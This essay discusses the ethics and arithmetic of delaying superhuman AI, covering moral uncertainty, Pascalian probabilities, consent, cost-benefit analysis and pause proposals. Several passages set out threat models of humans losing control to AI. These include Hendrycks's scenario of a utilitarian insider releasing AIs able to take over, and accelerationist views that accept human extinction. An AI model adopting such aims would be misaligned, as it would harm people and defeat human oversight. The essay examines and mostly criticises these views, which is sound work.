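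People might face the choice covered by the 1% rule only once, because a successful launch of superhuman AI would largely end the trade-off between speed and survival. One critic warned that a society which followed the rule every year for a century would probably destroy itself, since a 1% risk taken a hundred times compounds to 63%. That would be true if the same choice came up each year.

### Being unsure which view is right

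Barnett believes the risk is low, but he also rejects the impersonal argument on moral grounds. He writes that if more than 10²³ possible people have significant moral weight, the billions alive now become a rounding error, and he calls this a ghastly moral stance. He acknowledges that his own case for faster AI depends largely on the risk being low.

Someone who sees merit in his complaint but still thinks that future people matter is unsure which moral view is correct. Philosophers have proposed several ways to act under such uncertainty.

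One way to handle moral uncertainty is to treat it like any other uncertainty, multiplying the value each theory gives to an option by the chance that the theory is true and adding up the results. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017), Greaves and Ord find that this method tends to favor the same options as the total view when populations are large, even for people who think the total view is probably false. Suppose you give the total view a 1% chance of being right and expect 10¹⁴ future lives. In the worked example with a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting 30 years raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%. That is worth 0.01 × 0.16 × 10¹⁴, or 160 billion lives, about 20 times the number of people alive now. Barnett's complaint then applies almost as strongly as if you were certain of the total view.

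The method also needs a common unit, and it isn't obvious that a life has the same value under both theories. An alternative is to score each theory's best option 100 and its worst 0. The table shows these scores for three launch dates in the same example, using Bostrom's 2.5% death rate for living people.

| | Launch now | Wait 10 years | Wait 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good long-run outcome | 80% | 92% | 96% |
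| Life expectancy of people alive now | 1,120 years | 1,019 years | 676 years |
| Score on the impersonal view | 0 | 73 | 100 |
| Score on the person-affecting view | 100 | 77 | 0 |
| Average, if both are equally likely | 50 | 75 | 50 |

Waiting ten years scores best for anyone who gives the impersonal view between about a 24% and a 74% chance of being right. It isn't the best option under either view, but it achieves about three-quarters of the best possible score under each. However, the scores depend on which options are compared, and adding a very bad option can change which one scores best. Philosophers regard this as a serious weakness of the method.

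Bostrom suggests a "moral parliament", in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how plausible it is and the delegates bargain. The person-affecting delegates care about every year of delay, while the impersonal delegates hardly mind which decade the launch happens in, provided it is safe. An obvious deal would be to spend heavily on safety now, which both sides want, and then pause only while the risk is falling fast.

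### If value does not simply add up

Another way to stop huge numbers from taking over is to deny that a million happy lives are a thousand times as good as a thousand. Someone might hold, for example, that the value of extra people levels off. That helps the living only if it levels off early. Suppose that everyone who might ever live after us counts together for no more than W present lives, and that a ten-year delay costs 620 million lives and removes one percentage point of extinction risk. The delay is worthwhile if

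0.01 × (8.2 billion + W) > 620 million, so W > about 54 billion.

A person could therefore give all future generations together only seven times the weight of the people alive now, and still favour that delay.

Average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, seems to be a more thorough escape, because adding people doesn't in itself make an outcome better. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2024), Tarsney and the philosopher Teruji Thomas show that the escape often fails. They consider the lives that our choices can't affect, such as those of past people, past animals and any beings on distant planets. Let N be the number of these lives and a their average well-being. If we add n people with well-being w, the average rises by

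n × (w − a) ÷ (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, this is very close to n × (w − a) ÷ N, so adding twice as many people does almost exactly twice as much good. The average view then ranks our options much as a total view would, except that a new life has to be better than the existing average to count as an improvement. Tarsney and Thomas find similar results for a range of other theories that don't simply sum value across lives, so arguments based on the size of the future can still apply for people who reject total utilitarianism.

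On the average view, how bad extinction is can depend on which other lives exist or have existed. If most lives so far have been those of wild animals with little well-being, an ordinary human life is well above average and extinction looks terrible. If the universe already contains many beings far happier than we will ever be, adding humans lowers the average, so extinction makes the outcome better. It seems odd that whether we should prevent our extinction could depend on how happy distant aliens are, and many philosophers take this as a reason to reject the average view altogether.

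The future could also be so large that n is much greater than N. The average is then close to w, and enlarging the future further adds almost nothing to it. But extinction would leave the average at a, so preventing it can still be very valuable. Delaying the future by a few years hardly changes the average, so the ratio claim still holds.

### Tiny chances of enormous value

The last objection is that we should distrust very small probabilities of very large payoffs. Suppose a stranger promises you 10⁴⁵ happy lives in return for your wallet, and you think the offer has a one in 10³⁰ chance of being genuine. The expected gain is 10¹⁵ lives, yet most people would keep the wallet. Philosophers call such offers "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven is worth a wager.

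Refusing also creates a problem, however, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas describe in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024). Imagine that you are certain to live one more year. Someone repeatedly offers you a swap that makes that time ten times longer but lowers your chance of getting it by 0.1%. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 10,000 of them you have about one chance in 22,000 of an unimaginably long life, and otherwise you die at once.

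Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has one of three unattractive results. You can be reckless and always swap a chance of a prize for a slightly smaller chance of a better one. You can be timid and at some point refuse such a swap, however much better the new prize is. Or you can say that each swap improves your position but all of them together make it worse, which means denying that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

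Hayden Wilkinson accepts the reckless result in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He argues that people who reject it must let irrelevant facts affect their choices. For example, whether they should take a gamble today could depend on how good life was in ancient Egypt, because that affects the total value of the world even though nobody can change it. Wilkinson finds this harder to believe than the claim that a tiny chance of something good enough is worth a sacrifice. But his argument doesn't make the stranger's offer any more appealing, and someone can still respond to the paradox by being timid and accepting the drawbacks.

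For the world as a whole, the decision about superhuman AI doesn't depend on tiny probabilities of catastrophe. In a February 2026 survey answered by 59 leaders and researchers working on existential risk and AI safety, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. They chose to work on the problem, so other people's estimates may be much lower. But even someone who puts the risk from AI at 2% and expects a pause to halve it would expect the pause to lower the risk by one percentage point, or one chance in a hundred. Governments build flood defences against less likely events. Even a person who ignored every probability below one in a million would have to take a reduction of that size seriously.

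Estimates of the future's size can still depend on tiny probabilities. Someone who sees a one-in-a-billion chance that anyone will settle other galaxies might want to leave those galaxies out. That would make the estimate far smaller, but a one-in-a-hundred risk to people alive now and to many later generations on Earth would remain.

The Pascalian objection is stronger when a single person decides how to use their career or money. One donor or researcher might change the risk by one part in a billion. Greenblatt points out that people don't usually consider it Pascalian to vote, fight in a war, or campaign for a policy that might make nuclear war less likely, although one person rarely decides the result. He also thinks most people wouldn't call it Pascalian to enter a lottery with a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning, if the prize were large enough to make the ticket worth buying.

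Small individual reductions in extinction risk matter in practice because they can add up. If a million people could each lower the risk by one part in a billion, together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points and save about eight million living people in expectation. But if each of them ignored any chance below one in a million, nobody would act. This reasoning is weaker for someone whose effort isn't part of a larger one, or who can't tell whether it raises or lowers the risk.

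## Whether this reasoning should decide policy

If a government took Bostrom's 2003 paper literally, it would delay superhuman AI for 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. That is more than thirty times as long as our species has existed. No current proposal for delay comes close to that. But if an argument leads to a policy that most people would find absurd, they have reason to distrust it as support for a milder one.

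### Taking the numbers literally

The 10-million-year figure applies only if nothing else goes wrong while people wait. A real pause of that length would almost certainly end in extinction. Even if natural disasters were the only danger, at Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10 million years. With that risk included, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of about 10,000 years, or about 10 years if the background risk is 0.1% a year.

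Doubt about the model also rules out the longest pauses. Suppose you are 99% sure that humanity could make itself perfectly safe while it waited, but think there is a 1% chance that a background risk of 0.1% a year would continue until AI ended it. If the risk did continue, a 10-million-year pause would almost certainly end in catastrophe, so the pause loses about 1% of the future's expected value, which is as much as it gains. A ten-year pause loses only about 0.01%, so this doubt hardly affects the pauses that people actually propose.

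Doubt does less to weaken another implication of this reasoning. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. A government that believed this could conclude that it was right to kill 50 million people to achieve that reduction. Even if the government gave Bostrom's population estimate only a one in a hundred chance of being right, the reduction would still be worth a million lives.

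In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) gives a more everyday example. Whenever he crosses a street, there is a minute chance that he starts a chain of events leading to global catastrophe, just as wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to a world war. He puts the chance above 10⁻³⁰. On some of Bostrom's larger population estimates, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths, so nobody could ever justify crossing a street.

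One answer is that staying at home could start such a chain too. If nobody can tell which choice is more dangerous, the two risks cancel out and you may as well cross. Similarly, no government can measure a change of a millionth of a percentage point, and a government that killed millions of people would probably raise the risk of war by far more than that. This answer is usually good enough, but it makes the wrongness of mass murder depend on a forecast of its effects.

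Many people would rather rely on a side-constraint, a rule against treating people in certain ways, however much good it would do. For example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to give the organs to five others. Strict total utilitarianism doesn't allow such rules, but someone can accept them and still believe that future lives matter as much as present ones. Similarly, Ord notes, most people think everyone matters equally wherever they were born, but they don't conclude that a government may demand any sacrifice from its citizens to help foreigners.

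Side-constraints rule out the killing, but it is less clear that they rule out a long pause. People who died during a pause would die of cancer or old age, and most moral views forbid killing more strictly than failing to save. A ban on superhuman AI falls between the two, because the government would stop other people from building something that might save lives. The government would be like a police officer who stops an ambulance at a bridge that may be about to collapse. Whether the officer is right depends on how likely the collapse is and how many people are on the bridge.

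A limit on what one generation must give up for later ones would rule out a very long pause. But philosophers have not agreed on where to set that limit, and a formula can't decide it. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) makes the same point about risk policy in general. Calculations are indispensable for exposing inconsistencies, but no agreed set of principles decides every case, because political questions are not purely mathematical.

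### Who has agreed to the risk

In a 2016 book, Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians treating Bostrom's claim about the millionth of a percentage point as "a guide to policy worth taking literally". In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he says the same about Bostrom's paper on timing, which counts only people alive now and mostly favours an early launch. He was particularly worried that Amodei would read it and feel encouraged to race ahead, though Amodei has since called for slower progress. Bostrom's two papers count different people and give nearly opposite advice, so Häggström's complaint can't be only about astronomical numbers. He objects to anyone using a calculation to decide a question without asking the people at risk.

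His 2025 paper explains this with a taxi ride. You are riding with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks the head of an AI company has even more reason to hold back than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake instead of four, and the driver asked his passengers first, while the company has not asked the people it puts at risk.

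The comparison understates what AI might offer. Saving five minutes on a taxi ride is a trivial gain, while a successful AI launch might add centuries to people's lives. Someone who expects that much from AI could argue that a closer comparison is a taxi taking its passengers to a hospital for urgent treatment.

Still, doctors need informed consent before they operate, even from a dying patient. Häggström admits that this rule is hard to apply to a whole society. If every person had a veto, almost no large project could go ahead. If a majority can decide, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues, the result is no longer informed consent, because people who disagree can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, which would need elections in which the risk from AI was a central issue and voters understood it. He wrote in August 2025 that neither condition had been met. In the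 2026 essay, he puts the minimum at consent from "a solid majority of the world's population".

The proposal would be hard to carry out, because the world has no institution that could hold such a vote and many governments don't let their own citizens vote freely. It also requires permission only for launching, although people who die during a delay have not agreed to the delay either. Häggström guesses that most people would turn down a long life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, but a dying person might answer differently from a healthy one.

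Future people also cannot vote. If they count as much as the impersonal view holds, people alive now have no right to gamble with their existence, even by unanimous vote. So someone who holds that view should not consider the consent of people alive now sufficient, though it may be necessary.

For the next few years, requiring consent and caring about the far future would probably lead to the same policy, because both are reasons not to launch while the risk is high. They would conflict later, for example if researchers had reduced launch risk to 1% and thought they could not reduce it further, while most of the world still wanted to wait. The impersonal calculation would then favour launching against the majority's wishes. Anyone who thinks the public should make this decision has to accept that the public may choose the option that is worse by that calculation.

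### Utilitarians inside AI companies

Consent matters even more if the people building superhuman AI want a future that most of the public would reject. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that many of them might. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, September 2026), he starts from the total utilitarian view that a being's species doesn't affect how much its happiness counts. On that view, if AIs could feel more pleasure than humans from the same amount of energy, giving AIs all the resources would produce the greatest total well-being.

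Philosophers call a being like this a utility monster. Hendrycks quotes a paper in which Shulman and Bostrom rename it a "super-beneficiary" and describe a compromise that gives such AIs 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He accepts that few people in AI companies may want humans to die out, but he fears they will face a choice in which protecting humans limits total happiness. For example, if voters decided to keep humans in control of society permanently, a utilitarian employee who thought this would waste most of the future might release AIs able to take over, and accept some risk of human extinction.

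Hendrycks also notes that an "existential risk" need not be a risk to humans. He says that Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished x-risk, the danger to all intelligent life that originates on Earth, from hx-risk, the danger to humans. If happy AIs replaced us, the x-risk would be negligible, so following Bostrom's instruction to minimise existential risk would not protect the human species.

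Hendrycks's evidence that people in AI companies think this way is weaker than his account of the theory. He cites one person's estimate, from the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior. Hendrycks also lists personal and professional ties between AI companies and the effective altruism movement, but such ties don't make someone a utilitarian, and many utilitarians oppose replacing humans.

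Some of them replied in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the essay. One commenter said that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction, and argued that a utilitarian can want humans to stay in control because AIs may be incapable of well-being, may suffer, or may not create a flourishing future. Another pointed out that someone who wants a universe of happy AIs has to solve alignment first, since a misaligned AI would pursue its own arbitrary goals.

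A utilitarian would also lose very little by waiting to learn whether AIs can be happy, since a century's delay puts only about 1 part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Even someone who is 99% sure that AIs would have wonderful lives therefore has a strong reason to keep humans in control for now. That reason no longer applies if people would refuse to hand over power even after the question was settled, which is close to the case that worries Hendrycks.

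Commenters also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes the conclusion it leads to. Slave owners also disliked the conclusions impartiality led to, so dislike alone is a poor reason to reject it. Hendrycks proposes Eigenism instead, which gives other people more weight the more closely connected we are to them, as parents do with their children. One commenter objected that this could justify favouring one's own sex or nation. By the commenter's reading, the paper that sets out Eigenism gives a family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined, which is much harder to defend than favouring one's own children.

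Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do most AI research, the US government could block utilitarians' influence inside AI companies, which he calls an insider threat. Officials would then have to decide which moral beliefs disqualify someone from a job. They could prevent the same harm by limiting what staff can do. If no small group can release a powerful system without outside approval, it doesn't matter whether the group consists of utilitarians, spies or ambitious executives. Hendrycks's essay is a good argument for such controls even if he has misjudged the utilitarians.

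### One formula, opposite advice

People who agree on ethics can still reach opposite conclusions when they use the rule for choosing a launch date. The table starts from the earlier worked example and changes one input at a time, keeping each change. No input in the first column changes by more than a factor of two.

| Inputs | Best wait, background risk 0.1% a year | Best wait, background risk 0.3% a year |
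|---|---|---|
| Launch risk 20%, falling by 10% a year; an AI-run future is worthless | 30 years | 19 years |
| Launch risk starts at 10% instead | 23 years | 12 years |
| Launch risk also falls by only 5% a year | 33 years | 11 years |
| An AI-run future is also half as good as a human-run one | 19 years | launch now |

Nobody knows any of these inputs to within a factor of two or three. A company that wanted to launch and its critics could each commission an arithmetically correct report that supported their position, the company using the bottom right-hand corner and the critics using the top left.

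Real disagreements follow this pattern. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would not halt AI development for a risk of extinction below 2%. He proposed calling this limit a person's Faust parameter, a term Häggström also uses. Aaronson argues that AI might save humanity from other dangers, so he is weighing launch risk against background risk. Häggström doesn't give his own limit, but he thinks the present risk is well above 10%, which would far exceed Aaronson's limit.

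Häggström adds that the limit can't apply separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Two people who both say they accept "2%" may therefore be thinking of very different total risks.

Any method that uses evidence will give different answers when people disagree about the evidence, so the table doesn't refute the formula. The table also makes the decision look more sensitive to that disagreement than it is, because one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. If the top left-hand corner is correct and people launch at once, they lose about 16% of the value of a perfect future compared with waiting for the best length of time. If the bottom right-hand corner is correct and they wait 30 years, they lose about 5%. Waiting ten years would lose about 4% in the first case and 1% in the second. On these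 numbers, someone who couldn't decide between the two would do fairly well by waiting a decade.

That calculation leaves out the people who would die during the decade. It also assumes that safety improves steadily, so a company could dispute it by choosing different inputs. A government that used such a model should publish its inputs and say which ones would change the decision if they were different. Outsiders could then debate the rate of safety progress instead of a launch date.

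### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments already have a method for weighing money against lives, and it gives no special weight to the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democracies should use it for catastrophes too. They think the best-known longtermist argument justifies too much. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, then almost any sacrifice now is worth a minute cut in existential risk. A government could then justify paying researchers large salaries not to work on risky technology, or building underground colonies whose residents never came out. Voters would soon remove a government that cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts to fund such projects.

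Their alternative starts from what people will pay for their own safety. Economists calculate the value of a statistical life from evidence such as the extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, one life is worth $7 million. That is the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and its main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million.

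Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Combining Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war gives at least a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

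They consider a programme that includes better protective equipment, vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waterways for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans would then be:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, so the programme lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
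2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The programme therefore passes the test even on cautious assumptions. Americans already alive gain about 80% of the years of life it saves, and their share alone is worth $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley actually expect the programme to cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost with the department's main figure for the value of a life and a 3% discount rate.

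The weakest number is the estimated cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that we can't tell apart from ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement they have no data to confirm. On the most cautious assumptions, the programme must cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points to break even, which leaves little room for the estimate to be too high.

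The pandemic part of the programme has firmer support, because its value can be estimated without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the proposed pandemic measures cost.

AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme. By the same cautious method, that spending is worth its cost if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 chance in 65,000. People can support it without believing in the settlement of other galaxies.

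Delaying superhuman AI is a harder case, because delay may mean more deaths as well as lost money. If AI would have prevented most deaths, the calculation weighs lives against lives, so their dollar value largely cancels out. The answer is then close to the earlier one for people alive now, for whom a year's delay would be worthwhile only if it removed up to 0.75 percentage points of extinction risk. Cost-benefit analysis clearly favours cheap safety work, but it favours delay only if delay removes a lot of risk or AI would save fewer lives than its supporters hope.

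Shulman and Thornley claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. A strict longtermist might object that even a small difference matters. If the cheaper cost-benefit policy left an extra 0.1 percentage points of risk, and 10¹⁴ future lives were at stake, the expected loss would be 100 billion lives. But the longtermist policy would not remove that risk either if voters rejected it after one election.

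Ord doesn't accept that longtermists ask for too much. In *The Precipice*, he suggested that the world raise its spending on existential risk at least a hundredfold, perhaps reaching 1% of global output in the long run. Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost less than 0.2% of American output a year. Ord's target is several times higher, but it would not impoverish anyone. His approach, however, lacks a rule for when to stop spending. A civil servant needs to know how much risk a programme must remove for each billion dollars, and the claim that the future matters enormously doesn't provide that figure.

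Shulman and Thornley give longtermists a limited role, which is to try to persuade people to pay for things that mainly benefit later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. Governments should fund these things when enough people are willing to pay. On this view, future generations, like wild animals or ancient buildings, count in public decisions to the extent that citizens care about them. Someone who believes that future people have rights of their own will think this gives them too little weight.

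### What supporters of delay rely on

The most detailed current proposal for delay rests on dangers to people alive now. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario in which the US and Chinese governments agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project argues for delay mainly because humans may lose control of AI and die, or a tiny group may use an obedient AI to take control of everyone else. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 podcast interview, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo adds job losses, world war and misuse by terrorists. He also told Axios' *First look* that delay would give society more time to prepare.

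Kokotajlo thinks that humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the present race continues. If governments followed his plan, he would still expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. On these estimates, the plan would cut the risk by at least 35 percentage points. If losing control means that everyone dies, that saves 2.9 billion people in expectation, while about 620 million would die during a ten-year delay. Even if losing control killed only a quarter of people, the delay would save more lives than would be lost during it. The number of deaths during the delay would probably be lower than 620 million, because the plan allows AI as capable as top human experts from the mid-2030s, and such AI could cure many diseases.

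The plan's supporters have thought about the far future, but they don't use it to justify the delay. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved its account of how galaxies would be shared out as property to an epilogue and a supplement because they feared it would put off policymakers in Washington. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality* criticises the epilogue for letting today's differences in wealth decide who owns the galaxies forever.

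Alexander also explains why the plan aims for a delay of about a decade. International agreements tend to collapse, and he notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous system in secret, which the team thinks would take more than ten years. Chips and algorithms will also improve until a small laboratory can do what now takes a huge data centre. And as the risk from AI falls, the danger from nuclear war and engineered diseases grows until further delay does more harm than good. Alexander thinks this last reason alone would allow a slightly longer delay, of decades rather than centuries. His reasoning matches the rule for choosing a launch date and doesn't rely on the loss of galaxies.

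Yudkowsky and Soares would delay for much longer if necessary. They care about the far future, but their main claim is that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, everyone alive will die, which is reason enough to stop for anyone who believes it. Häggström agrees with longtermists on much, but now considers their argument "an impractical detour" when the danger is that AI will kill you and your family by 2030. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, also asks governments to act now rather than wait for another warning.

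When the risk is low or the delay is long, the case for delay depends on counting future generations. The table shows the longest delay that would save more living people than it lets die, assuming that every death counts equally and that superhuman AI would have saved everyone who dies during the delay.

| Risk that launching now kills everyone | Longest delay, if it removes all the risk | Longest delay, if it removes half the risk |
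|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 7 years |
| 25% | 33 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 66 years | 33 years |

So someone who puts the risk at 2% and wants to wait ten years has to give some weight to people who don't exist yet, though far less than the weight of 10⁴⁵ lives. The same is true of someone who supports an open-ended pause. Kokotajlo's plan lets the pause continue until alignment is solved, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advised it. He expects that weaker AI would probably have cured ageing by then. If it hadn't, most people alive today would die before the launch, and the pause would mainly benefit their descendants.

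### What supporters of speed rely on

Opponents of delay also argue mostly from ordinary concerns. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the loudest objection to the 2040 plan is that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is nothing to slow down. Others expect it soon and want the cures it could bring. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title, arguing that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, because everyone eventually dies of something. wolajacy uses the same line against a pause. Applied to people alive now, this argument does not depend on any estimate of how many others might live later.

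Some accelerationists do appeal to what is good for the universe. Hendrycks quotes Guillaume Verdon, a founder of the movement, who wants to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe and thinks that attachment to the human form hinders this. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that human extinction might be acceptable if humans were really holding the universe back. These views depend on the value of what would replace us, so people who hold them may see no loss in an AI takeover. But they still have very little reason to hurry, because on Ord's estimate a ten-year delay would put only 1 part in 500 million of the reachable galaxies beyond the reach of both humans and machines.
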